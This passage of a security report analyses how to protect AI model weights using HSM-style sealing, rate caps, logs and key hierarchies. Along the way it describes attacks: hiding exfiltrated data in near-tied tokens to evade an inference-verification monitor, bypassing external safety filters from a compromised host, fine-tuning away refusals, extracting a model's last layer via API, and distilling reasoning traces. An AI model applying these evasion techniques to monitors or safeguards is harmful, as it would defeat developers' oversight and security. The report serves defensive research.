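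The recomputed tokens don't always match, even when the server hasn't been compromised. Chips round slightly differently depending on the order in which they add numbers, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is picked. An intruder can hide data in these near-ties. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that this leaves an intruder less than 0.5% of the original capacity to smuggle out data, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. They give the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

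The check requires trust in the recomputing server, the logs and the secrecy of the random sample. The recomputing server also holds the weights, so it needs as much protection as the servers it checks.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up, found that turning these measurements into a usable alarm is difficult. In its tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatched token. The researchers first tried an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method would class as dangerous, meaning both unlikely given the seed and far down the model's own ranking. It went off for nearly every stream of honest answers, and it missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because that intruder used only highly ranked tokens. Rinberg and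 colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so the failure is partly due to the follow-up's choice of alarm rule.

The new test treats a mismatch as suspicious when one token was clearly ahead, because a mismatch between two nearly equal tokens is probably due to rounding. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after suspicious answers and falls after normal ones, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs, if the prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used for calibration. The test caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and had no false alarms.

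The check did much worse against an intruder who knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught such an intruder sending 0.03 bits per token, though each trial lasted only 250 answers. Even a public service producing a million tokens a second would leak only 3.8 kB a second at that rate, so sending the 151 GB copy of Large 4 would take about 15 months. With a cap of 25,000 tokens a second, it would take about 50 years. The cap and the check are therefore much stronger together than either is alone. Leaking a 32-byte key would still take only about 8,400 tokens.

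Neither measure stops someone from training another model on the honest answers.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

Shielded racks block radio signals but don't respond if someone opens them. Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for accelerators, which could include erasing the data, but they leave the choice of mechanism to the developer. The 2025 proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would put an accelerator in a tamper-protected enclosure with a second processor that monitors how the accelerator is used. Their main purpose is to prove that chips follow agreed rules on AI development, but an enclosure that keeps the owner from interfering with the chip could also protect weights.

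A B200 that still had power could erase the weights in roughly 0.02 seconds, since it can overwrite its 183 GB of memory at about 8 TB a second. Detecting the intruder reliably is much harder, for three reasons.

Cooling makes tamper detection harder, because sensors have to cover the openings for air or liquid without mistaking ordinary vibration, pressure changes and heat for an attack. The problem gets worse if one case surrounds a whole rack. In a rack of four servers with eight B200s each, the GPUs alone can give off about 32 kW at their full rated power of roughly 1 kW per chip.

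Sealing a server also makes it hard to repair. An HSM's owner can throw away a broken unit, but a server with eight GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its owner will want to replace a single failed part. Opening the case would erase the weights, which the server could load again, but a fine mesh set in resin can't easily be reopened and resealed. A case with a door and switches is easier to service but also easier to defeat.

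False alarms matter more as the number of machines grows. If each server had one every ten years, a thousand servers would have about two a week. A server running inference could reload Large 4 in under a minute, but someone would first have to check that the alarm was false, because returning the key automatically would give an attacker unlimited attempts. In training, one false alarm could stop the whole run and send it back to the last checkpoint. A saboteur could also set off alarms on purpose. An HSM's owner accepts this risk for one small device with a backup elsewhere, but the risk is more serious for a cluster that has to run for months.

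### The people inside the boundary

Like an HSM, a weight enclave tightly limits what can leave it and responds to tampering, but its response is slower. Where protected material is accessible outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes, whereas an HSM erases its key almost at once. Reactive enclosures could close much of that gap.

Unlike an HSM, the enclave has people working inside it. Staff repair the machines that hold the readable weights, and the network cap can't stop them from carrying a copy out. All of Large 4 fits on a 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail, and copying it at 100 MB a second would take about three hours. Requiring signed code and double approval makes such a copy hard to start, and requiring two vetted people to be present means that a spy agency has to recruit or deceive both. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private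 company can vet its staff well enough against such an agency and ask whether governments will have to help.

They also want accelerators whose memory the host cannot access, so that someone inside the room still couldn't get into the chip's memory. Chip designers need years to add such features, but a developer can start on the walls, doors and rate limiter now. A frontier developer that wants protection against states before the end of the decade should probably build the room first and replace the chips as better ones arrive.

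## Using a sealed model through a compromised host

Walls, bandwidth caps and sealed chips are meant to keep the weights from leaving, but none stops an intruder from using the model in place. HSMs have the same limit, because an intruder on a connected server can use a key without taking it.

### Adobe's signing key

In July 2012, attackers got malware signed with Adobe's signing key even though the key was in an HSM. Windows and security tools use such signatures to recognise a company's software, so the malware could pass as Adobe's own. AusCERT's *Upcoming Revocation of Adobe code signing certificate* (2012) reprints Adobe's advisory, which lists three malicious files with signature times on 25 and 26 July. Two belonged to pwdump7, a tool that extracts password hashes from Windows, and the third appeared to be an add-on for web servers.

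*Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's explanation of the attack. Adobe believed that the attackers first got into another of its machines and from there reached a build server, which turns source code into finished programs and routinely needed signatures. They used the server to request signatures for their own files "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software". Adobe confirmed that nobody had extracted the private key from the HSM.

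The build server's permissions were already narrow. Its account could read the source code of only one product, and it could use Adobe's key infrastructure only to request signatures, but signatures were all the attackers needed. The HSM couldn't have detected the malware, because an HSM normally receives only a digest of the file, and a password stealer's digest looks as random as any other file's.

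According to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012), Adobe shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving the malware. That ended the attackers' access, but the signatures they already had were still valid. On 4 October, Adobe revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July, so it also had to re-sign and reissue its own legitimate software. The damage was probably small. Sean (2012) reported in F-Secure's *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* that none of the signed files had turned up among the security company's customers.

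The industry has since required code-signing keys to be kept in HSMs or similar devices. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that from June 2023 the keys had to be generated and stored in certified hardware that won't export them. This should prevent many thefts of keys kept in ordinary files, but it would not have stopped the attack on Adobe, whose key was already in an HSM.

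### What an attacker on the host can do

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their threat model that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and the network. Suppose that the seal itself holds. (On NVIDIA's current GPUs, this means that the attacker hasn't got into the confidential virtual machine, where the weights are within reach.)

| Action | Can the attacker do it from the host? |
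|---|---|
| Run prompts | Yes, unless the sealed software checks who sent each one |
| Avoid safety filters | Yes, if the filters run outside the boundary |
| Read other users' prompts and answers | Yes, if the operator decrypts them before they enter the TEE |
| Stop or restart the model | Yes |
| Run the model on other machines | No |
| Fine-tune the model | No, unless the sealed device accepts fine-tuning requests from the host |
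| Use the model after eviction | No, but the attacker keeps the answers |

Filters are often separate programs that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. An attacker who sends prompts directly to the sealed model skips any filter that runs on another server. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, so it still applies. But the attacker can keep rephrasing a request without anyone noticing and closing the account.

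Encrypting users' traffic into the TEE helps with only one of these problems. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service, Model Vault Encrypted, that works this way. The customer's software encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, using keys the TEE generated. Cohere's staff and the cloud provider can't read the text, although the host can still see its size and timing. The encryption doesn't control who may use the model, because anyone with the TEE's public key, including an attacker on the host, can encrypt a prompt for it. Filters outside the TEE also can't check the text, because they receive only the encrypted version.

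The fine-tuning row matters because the device RAND proposed would support fine-tuning as well as inference. An attacker who could request both might train the model to stop refusing harmful requests without reading any weights. The device should therefore require separate approval for fine-tuning. It also has to block the composition attacks described earlier, or attackers could use their access to the model to steal its weights.

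Outsiders have reportedly used a restricted model without authorization, though through a supplier rather than a compromised host. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private Discord chat had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. SiliconANGLE (2026) says screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating. Despite the headline, neither report says the group took the weights, so even a perfect seal around them would not have kept these users out.

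### How much work a thief could steal

Asad and Grunseid measured 2,449 output tokens a second on their confidential server, with eight B200s running MiniMax-M2.7 and 32 requests at once. An attacker who used all of that for 30 days would get:

2,449 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds per day × 30 days ≈ 6.3 billion tokens

The server's maximum is higher. With 128 simultaneous requests, it produced 5,717 tokens a second in confidential mode, a rate of about 14.8 billion in 30 days.

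At Mistral's price for Large 4, $2.10 per million output tokens, 6.3 billion tokens would cost about $13,000. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, so a thief who could buy the same service would gain little by stealing it. The figure is only a rough guide, because MiniMax-M2.7 is a smaller model.

If the thief can't buy access to the model, the amount of work stolen is a better measure than the price. Thirty-two simultaneous requests could keep 32 AI agents working day and night, or about 23,000 hours of work a month. Using the server's whole capacity would be conspicuous because customers would stop getting answers, but using 1% would still provide 63 million tokens a month, or about 31,000 answers of 2,048 tokens each.

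How long the theft lasts depends on how soon someone notices. Adobe issued its public advisory about nine weeks after the malicious signatures were made. In that time, a thief using the whole server would get about 13 billion tokens.

### Which HSM safeguards carry over

HSM owners limit misuse in several ways. A sealed model could enforce a version of each inside its boundary, but each would still depend on something outside it.

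| Safeguard | What the sealed model can enforce | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised requests | A valid customer signature on every prompt | Customers' machines and accounts |
| Quorum | Several staff signatures for rare operations | The staff and their signing devices |
| Usage counter | An exact token count and a hard limit | Someone outside comparing the count with the bills |
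| Tamper-evident log | Signed entries, and a halt if nobody collects them | The host to deliver the entries |
| Content filter | A check on every prompt and answer | The quality of the filter |

**Authorised requests.** An HSM requires its users to log in, but Adobe's build server was a legitimate user. A sealed model could also require a customer's signature on each prompt. The developer would give the sealed software a signed list of customers' public keys, and each customer's software would sign its prompts. The host could then pass prompts along but not write its own. Checking the signatures would take almost no computing power, because a server producing 2,449 tokens a second finishes only about 1.2 answers per second if each answer is 2,048 tokens long.

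This works only if the customers' software does the signing. If a gateway at the developer signs for everyone, an intruder who takes over the gateway is in the same position as the attackers on Adobe's build server. Even with separate keys, a thief can steal a customer's key or open an account under a false name, but gets only the access that account allows.

**Quorums.** The owner of a valuable signing key can require several people to approve its use. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had a weaker safeguard when an intruder issued rogue certificates from its systems in 2011. CIO Australia reports that an operator had to insert a smartcard to activate the key in the HSM. But the card didn't approve each signature, so the intruder only needed a key that was already active. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, DigiNotar could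 not give investigators records of when its staff had used the cards.

Having a person approve every use is safer. SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware* reports that after the 2012 attack, Adobe's temporary signing service added "offline human verification" of the files. This is practical for a company that signs a limited number of programs but impractical for a model. At 1.2 answers a second, a server finishes about 72 a minute, so if each approval took a minute, 72 people would have to be on duty at all times for that one server.

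Quorums suit rare operations, such as loading the weights onto a new server, starting a fine-tuning run or replacing a filter. Thiergart and colleagues apply their two-person approval rule to such operations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to decrypt the weights, and logging each decryption. These measures make it harder for a thief to start the model on another machine but do not protect a server that is already running.

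**Usage counters.** A reply in *Nitrokey HSM*, a thread on an HSM maker's support forum, suggests using the device's count of key operations to detect unauthorised use. If Adobe had compared such a count with its build records, it might have found three signatures that the records didn't account for. Another reply notes that the counter doesn't include administrative operations, such as changing the PIN.

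A sealed model could count the tokens it produces, and the developer could compare that count with the number of tokens billed. Even a thief who took 1% of the output would leave a gap of about 2 million tokens a day. If every prompt needed a customer's signature, the thief would have to use a customer's account, and the stolen tokens would appear on that customer's bill instead.

A counter can also limit use in advance. Two or three staff members could sign a permit for one server to produce 212 million tokens, about a day's output, after which the sealed software would stop until it received another. A thief could use up part of the permit but not extend it. The thief might try restarting the server to reset the count, since a TEE without permanent storage would lose it. To prevent this, the software could choose a new random number at each start and accept only permits that include it.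 Staff would then have to sign a new permit after every restart, which is inconvenient in a large fleet.

**Logs.** An HSM's log has to be useful even if the host is hostile. In Entrust's *Audit Logging*, the HSM creates and signs the entries, and the host only relays them. Yubico's *Logging and Logs* describes how a small HSM, the YubiHSM 2, links its entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Each entry's hash covers the previous one:

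hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes or removes a log entry, the later hashes no longer match. The YubiHSM 2 stores only 62 entries and normally overwrites the oldest, but in Force Audit mode it refuses further commands until someone retrieves the log. Thales' *Audit Logging General Advice and Recommendations* describes a similar rule, under which normal cryptographic commands fail when the HSM's memory is full.

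A sealed model would need this rule too, because the host could otherwise discard the log. At 1.2 answers a second, a 62-entry log would fill in less than a minute, so the software would have to send entries continuously, encrypted for the developer's security team, and wait for signed receipts. If the software stopped answering after ten minutes without a receipt, the host could hide at most about 700 answers. An attacker could shut the model down by blocking the receipts, but anyone who controls the host can shut it down anyway.

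Logging the full text would take only about 1.3 GB a day per server, assuming prompts half as long as the answers. Privacy is the harder problem, since Cohere promises customers that its staff can't read their prompts. A developer could log only the customer, the time and the token count, plus the text of any exchange a filter flags. It would then have to tell customers that flagged text leaves the boundary.

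Filtering can work better in a sealed model than in an HSM, because the sealed software has access to the whole prompt and answer, not just a digest. A filter inside the boundary can check both, and the host can't skip it. Attestation would also show the developer which version of the filter is running.

Putting the filter inside the boundary enlarges the trusted computing base and makes updates harder. Developers change filters often, as people find new ways around them, and after each change the key service has to stop accepting the old version. A filter inside the boundary is also no harder to fool with a clever prompt, so it works best together with logs that record repeated attempts.

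### Is it enough to confine the thief?

If attackers copy a signing key, the owner can revoke the certificate, and most systems will eventually reject new signatures. A stolen model can't be revoked and works for anyone with suitable hardware, so preventing extraction is more valuable for weights than for most keys. An attacker who can only use the model in place loses access when evicted, can't fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and can't run it on a thousand servers. The attacker also has to stay inside the developer's systems, which gives the developer more chances to notice the intrusion.

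The opposing argument is that some answers do lasting harm. Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A thief who found one such flaw in a few hours could exploit it long after losing access to the model, just as Adobe's attackers kept the signatures they had obtained. A software maker can patch a flaw, but only after learning that it exists. The thief could also train another model on the model's answers.

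Use in place may matter even more for a model that does AI research, the kind the SL5 Standard is mainly meant to protect. A spy who could query such a model might not need its weights, because a few pages of research results could be worth more than a month of ordinary answers and would easily fit within any bandwidth cap.

How much it helps to confine the weights to sealed hardware depends on how many answers a thief needs. If the harm comes from volume, as with spam, fraud or a rival commercial service, confinement prevents most of it, because a few stolen servers can't match the output of a copied model. If a model can do serious damage in a single session, confinement still prevents the worst outcome, a permanent and unrestricted copy, but it isn't enough, because a thief could do that damage through a compromised host. A developer of such a model should treat request checks, filters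 and logs as part of the seal, and shouldn't load the weights onto any server that lacks them.

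## What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

Signed requests, token limits and filters control who uses a sealed model and for what, but every answer a legitimate customer receives reveals some of what training stored in the weights. HSMs don't have this problem, because cryptographers have defined how little a signature may reveal about the key and designed schemes to meet that definition.

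### The guarantee behind a signature

The standard definition of security for digital signatures is unforgeability under chosen messages, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published in 1988. It describes a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages, one after another, and the referee signs each of them.
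3. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the referee never signed.

A signature scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing has more than a negligible chance of signing a new message. Anyone who worked out the private key could do so, so a secure scheme also keeps the key secret, however many signatures an attacker could feasibly collect. Adobe's attackers could have requested a million signatures and been no closer to the key.

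An HSM's owner doesn't have to limit how many signatures it produces to keep the key safe. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and careless use can still expose the key, as when an ECDSA signer uses the same random number for two different messages.

Suppose the attacker plays the same game against a language model and wins by answering a new prompt about as well as the model would. Training another model on the answers is a good way to win, because training fits weights to examples so that they also work on new cases. Better mathematics can't prevent this, because answers that didn't help predict the model's other answers would look like random noise, and nobody would pay for them.

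### Extracting the last layer

A model's outputs can reveal even some of its exact weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial models through the API, the interface that customers' software uses to send prompts.

A language model's last step multiplies h internal numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each possible token. In a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, h (the model's width) is 8,192 and there are 32,000 tokens, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 8,192 columns of W. If an attacker collects many lists, the first 8,192 will normally be linearly independent, and every later one will be a weighted sum of those. Counting the independent lists therefore reveals the width. Singular value decomposition does this counting and also yields WG, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix.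 The outputs can't reveal G, because a model with last layer WG and internal numbers multiplied by G⁻¹ gives the same scores.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, which are closely related to the scores, for only the five most likely tokens. Customers could also add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, and these two features together were enough to reconstruct all the scores.

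| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that the widths were right. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, and the researchers didn't try to recover the last layer of either one, to keep those weights secure.

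The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama, it has 262 million weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, because those are nonlinear. Older attacks can copy whole networks exactly, but only much smaller and simpler ones.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. The possible defences all cost customers something.

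| Defence | Effect on the attack | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bias setting | Stops it | A way to force answers into a fixed format or adjust the model's style |
| Replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Stops it | Some of those uses |
| Refuse requests that use both bias and log-probabilities | Makes it about ten times as expensive | The ability to combine the two |
| Add noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | Accurate scores |
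| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Can hide the width | Some privacy, since the provider has to track queries across all customers |

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness. The attack needs either scores or some control over how the model chooses tokens, so a sealed accelerator that chose tokens itself and accepted no bias would block it. The accelerator would also have to restrict settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice is, because they might leak scores.

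### Which outputs teach the most

A distiller needs only enough good examples to train another model, not the exact weights. Token probabilities make each example more informative. Suppose the original model gives "begins" a 60% chance of coming next and "starts" 35%. A distiller who can see the probabilities learns both figures from one request, while one who sees only the chosen word would need about 2,300 samples to estimate the 35% to within about a percentage point.

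Embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers for use in search, are even more exposed because customers receive that list. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheaply training copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models from their API outputs, starting from the public model BERT.

The most valuable output of the latest language models is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls these traces a prime target. The final answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace shows the steps that led to it.

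Distillation that developers have done openly shows the benefit. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for smaller models it had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning traces, from its own 671-billion-parameter model, R1. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a 2024 mathematics competition, where R1 scored 80%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29% on the competition. The students started from capable open models, so the examples didn't supply all of their ability.

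Ordinary answers seem to teach less. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies impressed human raters by picking up ChatGPT's style, but they barely improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the examples contain little about either subject. Reasoning traces could explain the difference, but Anthropic gives no figures.

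### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported distillation by outsiders. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools.

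Google (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. The excerpts that the press published gave no comparable count.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers. It gives counts for five of them.

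| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 151 billion tokens, or 600 GB of text. That would cost about $320,000 at Mistral's price for Large 4, and even ten times as much would be far less than the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4. The distiller would still have to pay for its own training. The text would also be more than half the size of Large 4's weights, and because it would all leave as ordinary answers, a cap on outgoing data couldn't block it without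 also blocking customers.

These counts come from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders can't check them. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The US government supports the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of their AI development. But some of its details are doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

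Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. According to ASIS International, a White House memo claims only that distilled products can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at about seven months since 2023. Distillation may help keep the gap that small. A distiller can't start copying a model until it can query it, but it can start soon afterwards. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

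### Withholding information from customers

Providers have responded by showing less of the reasoning. Google and Anthropic give users summaries instead of full traces. A summary may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but an engineer trying to find where a long calculation went wrong loses the intermediate steps. Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that come before Claude's reasoning. This removes a common method of extraction but probably inconveniences developers who edit long conversations for legitimate reasons.

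A model still has its hidden reasoning and might repeat it, so the reasoning isn't secret the way an HSM's key is. One company sent Claude over 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Quotas are of limited use against someone with thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Providers therefore look for coordination between accounts and ask customers they find suspicious to prove their identity. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and giving customers easy access.

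NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, a defense that HSMs do not need when signing. The altered answers could spoil the distiller's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

None of this stops a company from buying answers that other people obtained legitimately. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, whose intermediaries had logged them.

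### A gate for the most revealing outputs

Some outputs are too revealing for the public but necessary for certain users, such as an auditor who needs token probabilities or an engineer who needs diagnostic data. Das (2026), in *Beyond Attestation*, proposes a gate for these outputs. It would work as follows:

1. The model computes the information inside the protected environment, and the information stays there.
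2. A validator checks who is asking, what kind of information and how much they want, where it will go, and how much the gate has already released.
3. The validator deducts the amount from a protected allowance and issues an approval for that release only.
4. A checkpoint at the boundary verifies the approval and either releases the information or blocks it.

If the allowance is 100 releases, the gate blocks the 101st. An attacker can't get more by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine from when the count was 20, because restoring the machine doesn't reset the count. Unlike attestation or a log, the gate allows or blocks each release before the information leaves.

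The hardest requirement is that every route out pass through the gate, including debugging tools and the links between GPUs. Das accepts that a software gateway can't ensure this. On NVIDIA's current GPUs, for example, the confidential virtual machine can copy protected memory out, so a gate that checked only API requests wouldn't block that route.

The proposal is an early-stage Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. It has one author, defines no protocol or chip design, and expires in March 2027. The IETF (2026) lists a patent disclosure that Das filed on the draft in August, so anyone who builds the gate may need a licence.

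The gate could make attacks like Carlini and colleagues' much harder, if nobody could collect many allowances by using many accounts. But Das says it doesn't restrict ordinary answers, which customers could still use for training. It would therefore do little against the campaigns that Anthropic described, because those relied mostly on answers that any customer could get.

### Exact parameters and abilities

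Sealing still forces an attacker to distill the model from its outputs, which is slower and less complete than stealing the weights. A thief gets all of the model's abilities at once, including ones nobody has thought to ask about. An attacker who distills has to train another model, which gains only what it can learn from the answers, and has to start again when a better model comes out. The provider also has a chance to notice the querying and cut it off.

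But distillation may be as risky for the public as theft, because the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. A developer that worries mainly about dangerous abilities therefore has to control who can query the model. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public.

Filters on a public model help less if other models have similar abilities. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distill the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Sealing Fable's weights would not have changed that choice.

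## Backup, recovery and moving sealed weights to new hardware

Distillation produces only an approximate copy of a model, but the developer needs exact copies of the weights because hardware breaks, goes out of support and gets replaced. HSM owners have the same problem with their keys, and they routinely copy non-exportable keys from device to device without being able to read them.

### How owners copy a key they can't export

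According to Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.3 Management Guide* (2025), a group of nShield HSMs shares one top key, the Security World key. The keys used for everyday work are usually stored outside the HSMs as encrypted files on an ordinary server, and owners can back them up like any other file. Entrust advises against storing these keys in the HSM's own permanent memory unless a regulator requires it, because doing so adds no security and makes recovery harder.

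When an owner sets up the group, the HSM also backs up the top key by encrypting recovery data for it and splitting the keys to that data across a set of smart cards. Anyone with enough of the cards and the recovery data can load the top key into another nShield HSM. The owner has to do this to replace a broken device, add a new one or upgrade the firmware.

Thales' Luna HSMs can copy keys directly to one another in encrypted form, which Thales calls cloning. Thales' *Domain Planning* explains that both devices must hold the same domain secret, which the owner can keep on a physical token or split among several people. Thales' *Cloning Protocols and Cipher Suite Selection* states that the source HSM won't clone a key to a device outside the domain or to one with a lower security profile.

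AWS also lets customers synchronise non-exportable keys between regions, but only to clusters cloned from their own. Those clusters share a masking key, which nobody can export and which AWS uses only for synchronisation.

The PKCS #11 flags described earlier restrict requests from calling software, but cloning uses a separate protocol between devices. "Non-exportable" therefore means that a key stays within a group of devices its owner controls.

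### How many people it takes to restore a key

Anything that lets an owner restore a key on a new device also lets a thief do it, so every recovery method is a way to export the key. Owners reduce this risk by requiring several people to act together, often using Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number s. The owner picks a random number a, defines f(x) = s + ax modulo a large prime, and gives the three people f(1), f(2) and f(3) as their shares. Two points determine a line, so any two people can find s. The first two, for example, calculate 2f(1) − f(2) = s. One share alone reveals nothing about s, because every value of s fits it equally well. A larger quorum needs a polynomial of higher degree.

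The quorum determines how a developer balances the risk of loss against the risk of theft. Suppose that in any year each card has a 5% chance of being lost and a separate 5% chance of being stolen, and that nobody replaces missing cards during the year.

| Cards needed | Chance that too few remain | Chance that a thief has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Under 0.0001% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
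| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

With five cards, requiring more of them for a quorum makes theft harder but loss more likely. A 5-of-9 quorum improves both figures, but it requires vetting nine people and assembling five of them. The calculation treats the cards as independent, an assumption that would fail if a spy agency targeted the whole group. Entrust recommends quorums such as 3 of 5 or 5 of 9 for the cards that protect everyday keys, because an owner holding the required number then knows that the remaining cards can't form a second quorum.

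### Destroying the cards

Apple made the opposite choice for iCloud Keychain, its service for storing users' passwords. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, clusters of HSMs guard the records that let users recover their passwords on a new device. The HSMs' firmware destroys a record after the tenth failed guess at the user's security code. Apple has destroyed the administrator cards needed to change the firmware. If someone tries to alter the firmware or access the private key, the cluster deletes the key.

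This removes an export path that an insider or a government could otherwise use. Apple can accept the risk of losing records because the loss is usually repairable. Users whose records disappear receive a message and can enrol again, and those who still have a working device still have their passwords. A developer that did the same with the only key to its weights could not recover the weights if that key were lost.

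### A key hierarchy for weights

A developer can adapt the HSM owners' method by encrypting the weights in pieces, called shards, and protecting the shard keys with one master key. Large 4's 1.05 TB of weights would make 21 shards of 50 GB each.

1. An HSM generates a master key and clones it to an HSM at a second site.
2. The HSM generates a data key for each shard, wraps it under the master key, and sends it in encrypted form to the attested machine that holds the finished weights.
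3. That machine encrypts the shards and signs a list of their fingerprints. The developer can store the shards and the wrapped keys almost anywhere.
4. When a server needs the model, it sends the HSM an attestation and a temporary public key.
5. Two members of staff sign an approval that names the server and the model version.
6. The HSM checks the attestation, both signatures, and the server's identity against the developer's list. It then unwraps the data keys and re-encrypts them with the server's public key.
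7. The server decrypts the shards, compares them with the fingerprints and loads the model.

The checks in step 6 should run inside the HSM. If a separate program runs them and then asks the HSM to unwrap the keys, an intruder on that program's machine can skip the checks. Adobe's attackers similarly used a build server that already had permission to request signatures. An ordinary HSM has no function for these checks, but some HSMs accept custom code that could perform them.

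Parts of a system for moving sealed weights to new hardware already exist. Fortanix sells software that releases keys only after attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil to ship encrypted weights as container images, the standard package for cloud software. The model's provider would release the decryption key only after checking the destination's attestation.

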